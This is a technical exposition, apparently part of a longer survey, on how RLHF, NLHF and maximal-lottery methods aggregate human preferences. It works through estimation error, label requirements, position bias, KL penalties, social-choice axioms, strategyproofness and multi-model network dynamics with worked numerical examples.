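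*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* cites Buening and coauthors (2025) on the vulnerability of standard preference learning to strategic misreporting, and lists several proposals that change the training method to make honest reporting the best strategy. Its own approach instead limits what a group can achieve. If a share w of annotators rank a response first, the response's probability must be at most γ₁w + γ₂ whatever they report, where γ₁ is positive and the two constants add up to one. A group smaller than the whole population can therefore never make its favourite certain.

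Both RLHF and NLHF violate this limit for every choice of constants, while random dictatorship satisfies it with γ₁ = 1. The violation can occur even when everyone reports honestly, because with only two responses, both methods always return the majority's favourite, however narrow the majority. The limit therefore restricts majority rule as well as manipulation, and the paper notes that it doesn't remove an individual's incentive to misreport.

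Another rule based on the same data wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) proves that if a rule uses only majority margins, treats all responses alike and never returns a dominated response, some annotator can sometimes lie and get a result that is better under every utility function that fits their ranking. Developers who want stronger protection need to collect different information, accept some inefficiency, or limit how far each person's answers can move the policy, as a KL penalty partly does.

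## How errors in the estimated margins change the lottery

Even if every annotator answers honestly, a developer has only estimates of the majority margins. A lottery based on good estimates is almost as hard to beat as the true maximal lottery, but its probabilities can be very different.

To see why it is hard to beat, let M be the true margins and M̂ the estimates, and suppose every estimate is within e of the truth. Let p̂ be a maximal lottery for the estimates. Against any rival lottery q,

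$$\hat p^{\top}Mq=\hat p^{\top}\hat Mq+\hat p^{\top}(M-\hat M)q\ \ge\ 0-e.$$

The term with M̂ alone is at least zero because p̂ is maximal for the estimates. The other term averages the errors, so it is at least −e. So if every estimated margin is within 0.05 of its true value, p̂ wins at least 47.5% of its comparisons against any rival, however many responses there are.

### Near-ties

The probabilities have no such protection. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by 0.02. The true maximal lottery returns each response a third of the time. Small errors in the estimates give these lotteries instead:

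| a over b | b over c | c over a | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, one estimate has the wrong sign, which makes b look like a Condorcet winner. Always returning b still performs well, since it loses to a by only 0.02. But two developers who sample different annotators from the same public could train models that answer the same prompt quite differently, though neither model would beat the other by much.

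The probabilities in a three-way cycle depend only on the ratios between the margins, so the same error matters more when the margins are small. For the twelve annotators, whose margins are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, errors of 0.01 change each probability by at most about 1.5 percentage points. A KL penalty also helps limit the effect of errors. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) proves that the penalty makes the equilibrium change gradually with the margins.

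Accurate margins can cause the same trouble if they describe the wrong population. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers prefer model 1 to both alternatives and model 2 to model 3, while Spanish speakers' majority preferences form a cycle. Every margin within each group is 0.6. If English speakers cast 49% of the votes, the lottery returns model 1 almost half the time and model 3 equally often, but if they cast 51%, it always returns model 1.

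### How many labels a developer needs

Suppose n randomly chosen annotators compare the same two responses. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the observed share differs from the true share by α or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nα²). An error in the share doubles in the margin, so a margin within 0.05 requires a share within 0.025. To get all three margins of a cycle within 0.05 with 95% confidence, we can solve

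$$3\cdot 2e^{-2n(0.025)^2}=0.05,$$

which gives about 3,800 labels per pair. The inequality is cautious, and the usual normal approximation gives about 2,300.

Near-ties need far more labels. If three margins are each 0.02, getting all their directions right takes about 24,000 labels per pair by the cautious calculation. With 1,000 per pair, the estimates would show a Condorcet winner about 58% of the time, although none exists.

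Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use the same inequality to show why reward models can need less data. With a hundred responses, estimating every pair's margin separately to within 0.05 takes about 9,800 labels per pair, or 48 million in total. If preferences have no cycles and one score per response explains them, all 99 comparisons involving a response help to estimate its score, and about 260 labels per pair are enough in their simple model.

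A neural preference model learns about each pair partly from comparisons of similar pairs, so it doesn't need thousands of labels for every pair. But its errors on similar pairs may all be in the same direction, and we can no longer use the calculation above to estimate their size.

### Getting the direction right

Shi and colleagues study what happens if a game uses distorted preferences. If a share t of people prefer the policy's response to its opponent's, the policy receives Ψ(t) instead of t. When no pair ties, they prove that the game always selects a Condorcet winner if and only if

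$$\Psi(t)\ge\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t>\tfrac12,\qquad \Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t<\tfrac12.$$

The reason is much the same as for undistorted margins. Against an opponent that always returns the Condorcet winner, every other policy has a payoff below Ψ(1/2). This argument uses only comparisons that involve the winner, so errors in the others don't affect the result.

The condition is harder to meet than it sounds because it has to hold against every rival. In tests by Formenti and colleagues, the average prediction of five preference models favoured the wrong response in 24.3% of unseen comparisons, as judged by a language model standing in for people. If such errors were independent, a Condorcet winner with nine rivals would win all nine estimated comparisons only 8% of the time. Many of the errors, though not all, are probably on near-ties, where they do little harm.

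Staying inside the Smith set requires more. Shi and colleagues prove that if Ψ has no jump at 1/2, it must also satisfy

$$\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)=2\Psi(\tfrac12).$$

This condition makes the game symmetric and is the same as Fishburn's requirement that the payoff be an odd function of the margin. For example, log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), satisfy it.

To see what can go wrong without symmetry, suppose a, b and c form a cycle with majorities of 70%, and a fourth response, d, loses to each of them by 51% to 49%. A preference model predicts d's comparisons correctly. For each pair in the cycle, it gives the stronger response a 60% chance of winning when that response comes first, and the weaker response a 30% chance when the weaker one comes first. Every prediction is on the correct side of 50%, but the two predictions for each pair in the cycle add up to 90% instead of 100%.

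Against an opponent that mixes a, b and c equally, the model predicts that each of those three will win (50 + 60 + 30)/3, or about 47%, of its comparisons. It predicts 49% for d, and d does at least that well against every opponent. The policy that solves the max-min problem therefore always returns d, which loses to everything else. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including that of Munos and colleagues, don't guarantee that the predictions for the two orders of a pair add up to one.

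### When the order of the responses matters

A model's predicted probabilities for the two orders of a pair often fail to sum to one because the model favours the response in a particular position. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested RRM-7B, a model that judges pairs of responses, on an instruction-following benchmark. It scored 75.8 with the responses in one order and 29.6 in another.

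Developers can run each comparison in both orders and average the results. In the example with d, the stronger response's two estimates are 60% and 100 − 30 = 70%, which average to 65%. The game is then symmetric, and the policy mixes a, b and c equally.

*OSCAR* (2026) shows that averaging over both response orders removes a judge's preference for a position but makes the judge seem less sensitive to quality than it is. Suppose a judge would reproduce the twelve annotators' shares, except that it picks the first of two equally good responses 88% of the time. Under *OSCAR*'s logistic model, averaging shrinks the margins from 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 to about 0.25, 0.07 and 0.15. The lottery hardly changes, from 17%, 33% and 50% to 15%, 32% and 53%. But the smaller margins are harder to distinguish from zero, so the developer needs more comparisons.

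### Comparisons nobody made

If nobody has compared two responses, the developer still has to enter a margin for that pair. Khalaf and colleagues use zero. In the necklace example, suppose no annotator compared the guide with the question. Entering zero for that pair makes always returning the guide a maximal lottery, although two of the three annotators prefer the question. A preference model would supply an estimate instead, which might be better or worse than zero.

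To check that a lottery is maximal, we need only comparisons between the responses it uses and every other response on the list. If it uses three of a hundred responses, that is 294 of the 4,950 pairs. Comparisons among those three aren't enough, because any of the other 97 might beat them. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) states the same requirement for games in general, which is that the data must cover the equilibrium and every way that one player could depart from it.

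High average accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Suppose a model produces a terrible response 1% of the time, and everyone prefers any other response to it. The preference model predicts that the terrible response beats each alternative 60% of the time, but is right about all other pairs. Its average error over random pairs is only about 1.2 percentage points, yet the Nash policy always returns the terrible response.

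Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, make this precise for a method that needs no training. It samples responses from an existing model, compares them with a preference model, and draws its answer from the equilibrium of the estimated game. With enough samples, no rival beats it by an expected margin of more than

$$3\,\varepsilon\,C,$$

where ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs sampled from the existing model, and C is one divided by the probability of the rarest response. If there are ten equally likely responses and ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.3. With a response that appears once in a thousand samples, the bound exceeds 1 and says nothing. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that in the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

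### Planning for the worst margins

The idea behind robust lotteries, which prepare for changes in the mix of groups, also works for errors in the margins. Suppose there are two responses, a beats b by an estimated margin m, and the true margin may differ by up to e. If m is smaller than e, the safest lottery returns a with probability

$$p(a)=\frac{e+m}{2e}.$$

With m = 0.02 and e = 0.05, this is 70%. The lottery can lose by at most 0.021, compared with 0.03 if it always returned a. The policy also no longer switches completely when one estimate crosses zero. However, it often returns b even when a really has the majority.

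In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to the game with a KL penalty. An imaginary adversary may change all the preference probabilities, as long as the total change, also measured by KL divergence, is at most ρ. The policy maximizes its score against the worst combination of opponent and preferences. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they solve an approximation and bound the error for short lists of responses.

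The first test used 60 artificial cycles, each with one narrow majority of 51.5–54% and two majorities of 75–90%. At ρ = 0.2, the worst-case score of an ordinary Nash policy was 0.032 below the best possible, while the robust policy came within 0.0014. But a budget of 0.2 allows errors large enough to reduce a 53% majority to 22% or reverse a 75% majority. Training for large errors can also hurt performance when errors are small. A policy trained with ρ = 0.4 did worse than the ordinary one when the actual changes were small.

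In another test, three simulated groups preferred detailed, short or balanced continuations of film reviews. Ahmed and colleagues compared the two policies under different mixes of group sizes. The robust policy won or tied under at least 77% of the mixes at every setting they report for their main comparison, and the smallest training budget worked best.

They also trained a small language model to summarize posts, using a preference model whose predictions formed a cycle on 1.4% of triples of responses. Three other language models judged the results. The robust policy won 58–73% of comparisons with Nash-MD in five of six tests, and 49% in the other. This suggests that the method can cope with different judges, but it doesn't show how well it would cope with errors in estimating people's preferences.

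Horwitz and colleagues study a different risk, that a policy with a good average may do very badly against some responses. They change the payoff to give those outcomes more weight. In a safety test, they counted a win only if a response was both preferred and safer. On the worst eighth of randomly chosen prompts, one policy using this payoff won 37% of the time, while a comparable ordinary policy won 27%. The reported variation was about ten percentage points for each, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

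### Training models to find the errors

Developers can also look for errors and collect more labels where they find them. Formenti and colleagues trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset and used disagreement among them to flag likely errors. The models' average prediction was right 92% of the time on the tenth of unseen comparisons where they agreed most, but only 59% of the time where they disagreed most.

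They then trained two language models to play a game. One writes a response that should leave little room for disagreement, and the other sees it and writes an alternative that makes the five preference models disagree as much as possible. After training, 34% of the pairs exceeded a level of disagreement that only 10% had exceeded before. The share of pairs that both exceeded this level and had a wrong average prediction rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

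This may not make labelling more efficient. Among the pairs above the threshold, the prediction was wrong about 30% of the time after training, down from roughly 44% before. If labels cost much more than generating responses, a developer might find more errors per label by generating many ordinary pairs and labelling the most disputed ones. Formenti and colleagues haven't yet tested whether correcting the errors they found makes the preference model more reliable.

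## What a penalty for leaving the reference model does to the axioms

Developers also limit the damage from errors by penalizing the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues argue that the preference model may be more accurate on the kinds of responses the reference policy produces, and that developers may already know the reference policy is safe. But a policy trained with this penalty is no longer a maximal lottery. The resulting rule must therefore fail at least one of Brandl and colleagues' conditions, since they proved that only maximal lotteries meet them all. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that NLHF approximates maximal lotteries and so inherits their good properties, but each property is worth checking separately.

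With the penalty, a policy π scores

$$P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

against a rival π′. The rival's penalty counts in π's favour, so the game is still symmetric, and an equilibrium policy scores at least 1/2 against every rival.

### The equilibrium

Suppose the opponent always uses policy π. The best reply maximizes its average win rate against π minus τ times its distance from the reference policy. This is the RLHF objective with a response's win rate as its score, so the solution has the same form as before. At equilibrium the policy is its own best reply, which gives

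$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi)/\tau}}{\sum_z \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{P(z\succ\pi)/\tau}}.$$

The policy appears on both sides, so this is a *fixed point*, and in general we have to solve for all the probabilities together.

Munos and colleagues prove that there is exactly one solution. To see why there can't be two, suppose π and ρ both satisfy the equation. Take logarithms, subtract one equation from the other, multiply by π(y) − ρ(y), and add up over all responses:

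$$\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\rho)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)\big]=P(\pi\succ\pi)-P(\pi\succ\rho)-P(\rho\succ\pi)+P(\rho\succ\rho).$$

The right-hand side is 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0. KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions, so π and ρ are the same.

With two responses, we can solve the equation directly. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a to b and the reference policy returns each half the time. Against an opponent that returns a, response a wins 50% of the time and b wins 40%. Against an opponent that returns b, response a wins 60% of the time and b wins 50%. Response a's win rate is therefore 0.1 higher whatever the opponent does, so a is e^(0.1/τ) times as likely as b. The policy returns a 73% of the time at τ = 0.1 and more than 99.99% of the time at τ = 0.01.

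The same τ has a different effect in RLHF. A Bradley–Terry model gives a 60% favourite a lead of about 0.41, compared with 0.1 in NLHF, so at τ = 0.1 RLHF would return option a 98% of the time. Because win rates can't exceed one, NLHF at τ = 0.1 would still return option b 0.7% of the time even if every annotator preferred a.

Even when preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, the two methods can disagree if the policy is constrained. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must return the first exactly twice as often as the second. The policy with the highest average score uses only the first two responses, but a policy that always returns the third beats it in 50.5% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues add that a penalty can have much the same effect as such a constraint.

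### Majority winners

The penalized policy gives positive probability to every response the reference policy can produce. Condorcet consistency therefore fails for every positive τ, unless the reference policy already returns only the Condorcet winner.

The Condorcet winner may not even be the most likely response. In the colour example, blue is the Condorcet winner, while red has the highest Borda score. If the reference policy returns each colour equally often, the equilibria are:

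| τ | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.1% | 27.0% | 35.9% |
| 0.5 | 39.5% | 21.5% | 39.0% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 0.005% | 99.99% |

A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, so a response's win rate against the policy is close to its win rate against the reference. The win rate against the reference is the response's Borda score when the alternatives are drawn from the reference policy. A strongly penalized NLHF policy therefore favours much the same responses as RLHF. Here red stays ahead of blue until τ falls below about 0.43, at which point green makes up less than a fifth of the policy's responses.

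The penalty also makes close votes count for less than clear ones. At τ = 0.1, with a reference policy that gives two responses equally often, a 51% majority gets its response 52.5% of the time, a 75% majority 92% and a 90% majority 98%. A 49% minority therefore gets its response 47.5% of the time, whereas under a maximal lottery it never would. But if the reference policy gives the minority's response only 1% of the time, the trained policy will also give it about 1% of the time.

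Another kind of penalty would keep Condorcet winners that win by a large enough margin. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) chooses the best AI systems for each prompt by solving a margin game between the systems, with a penalty of ρ/2 times the sum of the squared probabilities. Unlike KL, this penalty lets a probability reach zero. Solving for the equilibrium shows that a Condorcet winner gets all the probability if it beats every rival by a margin of at least ρ. In the paper's simulations with three voters, values of ρ up to 0.01 made no significant difference to how hard the lottery was to beat. The penalty works for choosing among ten systems, but for whole responses it would pull a language model towards giving every string of text the same probability.

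### Merged electorates

Population consistency still holds if τ and the reference policy stay the same. Suppose two groups of annotators have the same equilibrium policy π. In each group, τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals the win rate of response y against π plus a constant. Merging the groups averages their win rates, so π also satisfies this equation for the merged group and is its equilibrium.

The penalized rule even satisfies the stronger version of the axiom, which maximal lotteries violate. When the three annotators from the necklace example merge with three who hold the reverse rankings, the even mix that both groups chose remains the only equilibrium if the reference is also even.

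However, the axiom now applies to fewer cases, because under the penalty two groups have the same policy only if every response has the same win rate against that policy in both groups. Without a penalty, a group with a 60% majority for *a* and a group with an 80% majority for *a* have the same policy, which always returns *a*. At τ = 0.1 and with an even reference, the first group's policy returns *a* 73% of the time and the second's 95%.

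The guarantee no longer holds if τ differs between groups. If the second group used τ = 0.3, it would also return *a* 73% of the time. Merging the groups in equal numbers gives a 70% majority for *a*, which is then returned 88% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 66% at τ = 0.3. Only the average, τ = 0.2, gives 73% again.

### Responses that everyone rejects

If every annotator prefers x to y, then x has a higher win rate than y against the policy, for the same reason that it has a higher Borda score. By the fixed-point equation, training therefore multiplies the probability of x by a larger factor than that of y.

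The dominated response can still be more common than the one that dominates it. Suppose the reference policy returns a rambling answer 99.9% of the time and a clear one 0.1% of the time, and everyone prefers the clear one. The trained policy gives the clear answer only 13% of the time at τ = 0.1, but 96% of the time at τ = 0.05.

The advantage of x over y can also be tiny. In the last row of the colour table, red is less than half a percent more likely than green, although all five annotators prefer red to green. This is because the policy almost always returns blue, and red and green do equally well against blue.

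A weaker form of efficiency still holds for lotteries as a whole. Suppose every annotator with pairwise-comparison preferences finds a lottery q at least as good as the equilibrium π, and at least one finds it better. Then q wins more than half of its comparisons with π. Since π scores at least 1/2 against q in the penalized game, q's penalty must be larger. So any lottery that improves on the equilibrium in this way must be further from the reference policy.

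### Duplicates

Adding clones of a response leaves the other responses' probabilities unchanged if annotators are evenly split between the clones and the clones' reference probabilities add up to the original's.

Suppose developers ignore the second condition and give every candidate on their list the same reference probability. In the 60/40 example at τ = 0.1, adding one equally good copy of b cuts the probability of a from 73% to 58%. With a second copy, the three versions of b together get 52%, although 60% of annotators prefer a to each of them. A smaller τ greatly increases the number of versions of b required to match the probability of a, to about 22,000 at τ = 0.01.

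Training on all possible text avoids this inflation, because the reference policy already divides its probability among all wordings. But the result then depends on how often the reference policy gives each kind of answer. If a reference policy compared time to a river in 80% of its answers, as the models in the earlier test did, and annotators were evenly split between every pair of metaphors, training would leave that 80% unchanged.

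The first condition also matters. Suppose a and b tie, and each has half the reference probability. We replace b with two versions that have a quarter each, and everyone prefers the first version to the second. At τ = 0.1, a gets 58.5%, the better version of b gets 36.9% and the worse one gets 4.6%. Together, the two versions get 8.5 percentage points less than b did, even though each still ties with a.

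The loss comes from the penalty for choosing between the clones. The reference policy divides the group's probability among the clones according to ρ, and the trained policy according to t. The penalty affects the other responses as if the clones' total reference probability were multiplied by e^(−KL(t‖ρ)). Composition consistency also fails within the group, because the better clone gets 89% of the group's probability in this example but would get 99.3% if the two clones were the only candidates.

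### Which kind of independence?

Ma and colleagues credit Ezgi Korkmaz's 2026 paper, *The Axiomatic Value of Regularization in AI Alignment from Human Preferences*, with proving that the KL-regularized equilibrium satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, population consistency, a regularized form of efficiency, and approximate strategyproofness. The abstract of *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, which probably describes the same work, reports that a penalty improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner but that Borda's rule still fails key axioms with one.

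The first property can't be Luce's version of independence, which is about the ratio of two responses' probabilities. The fixed-point equation gives

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(a\succ\pi)-P(b\succ\pi)}{\tau}\right),$$

and the win rates on the right depend on every response that the policy uses. At τ = 0.5, red is slightly more likely than blue when green is available. Without green, blue is ahead by 55% to 45%.

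It also can't mean that the order of red and blue depends only on how people rank those two. If the two annotators who like red best moved green to the bottom of their rankings, blue would be more likely than red at every τ.

Arrow's condition for collective preferences does hold. The comparison P_τ(π ≻ π′) depends only on annotators' preferences between the responses that π and π′ can return, and on those responses' reference probabilities. Korkmaz's result probably refers to this condition, since the two stronger ones fail. It is less useful to a developer who adds or removes candidates. A maximal lottery stays the same when a response it never returns is removed, but the penalized policy can return every response that the reference policy can.

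### Small changes and small lies

Ma and colleagues prove a *Lipschitz bound* for games with a penalty, meaning that the equilibrium changes by at most a constant times the change in the margins. They assume that the penalty stays smooth when a probability reaches zero. KL does not, but the argument still works for it because every probability at equilibrium is positive.

We can get the constant by repeating the uniqueness proof with the true margins for one policy and the estimated margins for the other. The terms that cancelled before cancel again and leave only the estimation error. If every margin is within e of its true value, *Pinsker's inequality*, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, then implies that no response, or group of responses, changes its total probability by more than

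$$\frac{e}{4\tau}.$$

For margins within 0.05 and τ = 0.1, this is 12.5 percentage points. At τ = 0.01 the bound exceeds one and guarantees nothing.

In the earlier cycle with margins of 0.02, one estimate with the wrong sign made the maximal lottery always return b. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, the same error gives a, b and c probabilities of about 32%, 35% and 33%.

The bound also limits the gain from lying. One annotator out of n can change a margin by at most 2/n, so a lie moves at most 1/(2nτ) of the probability. With 1,001 annotators and τ = 0.1, the limit is half a percentage point, compared with the 40 points moved in the earlier example without a penalty.

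With enough annotators, developers can have both majority rule and protection against individual lies. With a million annotators and τ = 0.001, one person can change a response's probability by at most 0.05 percentage points, and with two responses and an even reference, the policy still chooses the response preferred by a 51% majority more than 99.99% of the time. This protection does not extend to large factions. A group with 40% of the annotators can change a margin by up to 0.8, so at τ = 0.1 the bound does not limit its influence.

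The penalty weakens the participation guarantee. Adding the penalty terms to the guarantee's proof shows that an annotator with pairwise-comparison preferences can now lose by taking part, but only if their participation moves the policy closer to the reference.

### As the penalty shrinks

A smaller τ brings the equilibrium closer to a maximal lottery. Consider a rival that always returns y. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1/π_ref(y)), and it can't score more than 1/2 against the equilibrium in the penalized game. Its actual win rate is therefore at most

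$$\frac12+\tau\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

As τ goes to zero, the second term disappears for every response that the reference policy can produce. The equilibrium converges to a maximal lottery over those responses or, if there are several, to the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy. No maximal lottery is ever closer to the reference policy than the equilibrium is, because a closer one would beat the equilibrium in the penalized game.

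For language models the bound can be very loose. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 1/3, the logarithm is about 110, and at τ = 0.01 the bound is above 100%. The guarantee is more useful for kinds of answers than for exact wordings. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and a rival always gives that answer, in the same mix of wordings. At the same τ, the rival wins at most 54.6% of its comparisons.

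A weak penalty also makes the equilibrium harder to compute. Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps of Nash-MD, the KL divergence of the current policy from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps at τ = 0.1 and 8 million at τ = 0.01. This bound is a worst case, so real training could need fewer steps. But it also assumes exact updates to every response's probability, so real training could fail to reach that divergence at all.

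### When the reference moves

Everything so far assumes a fixed reference policy. If developers instead replaced the reference with the current policy after every step, the penalty would limit only the size of each step, and the policy could move any distance over many steps. By a standard result about this kind of update, the average of all the policies approaches one that no rival beats more than 1/2 + 1/(8τ) of the time. A *stronger* penalty now brings the result closer to a maximal lottery. At τ = 10, no rival beats the average policy more than 51.25% of the time in the long run.

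Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, extends this to several models that learn from their own annotators and observe one another. In each round, a model improves its win rate against an opponent while staying close to a reference. The opponent and the reference can each be fixed or an average of the models it observes. A model's *influence* is its long-run share of the network's attention, which is higher when other influential models observe it.

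If both are fixed, the models never interact. The other three combinations lead to different voting rules:

- **Fixed reference, shared opponent:** This is the network version of NLHF. The models generally keep different policies. Any weighted average of these policies is approximately a maximal lottery for annotators weighted in the same way, so the process doesn't determine how much each group should count.
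- **Shared reference, fixed opponent:** All the models settle on the response with the highest weighted sum of rewards. A model's weight is its influence divided by its τ.
- **Shared reference, shared opponent:** The network's combined policy, averaged over time, is approximately a maximal lottery with the same weights.

One of Vojnović's examples has three models with equal τ. The central model has an influence of 1/4 and assigns a reward of 6 to response a and 0 to response b. The other two have an influence of 3/8 each and assign 0 to a and 1 to b. With a shared reference and a fixed opponent, a wins by 1.5 to 0.75, because the size of the central model's reward counts in full.

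If the opponent is shared too, only win rates matter. The central model's annotators almost always prefer a, but that is at most 0.5 above an even split, so they add only about 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125, in favor of a. The other two models' annotators prefer b 73% of the time, and together they add 0.75 × 0.23, or about 0.17, in favor of b. All three models therefore settle on b.

A model that never updates can override the preferences of other models' annotators. If the central model is frozen and the other two keep partly copying it, with a shared reference and opponent, they end up returning *a* 71% of the time even though their own annotators prefer *b*. Vojnović also shows that when the reference is shared, a model with faulty or manipulated rewards affects the outcome in proportion to its influence. Adding more models with sound rewards therefore gives little protection if they all weight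 the faulty one heavily.
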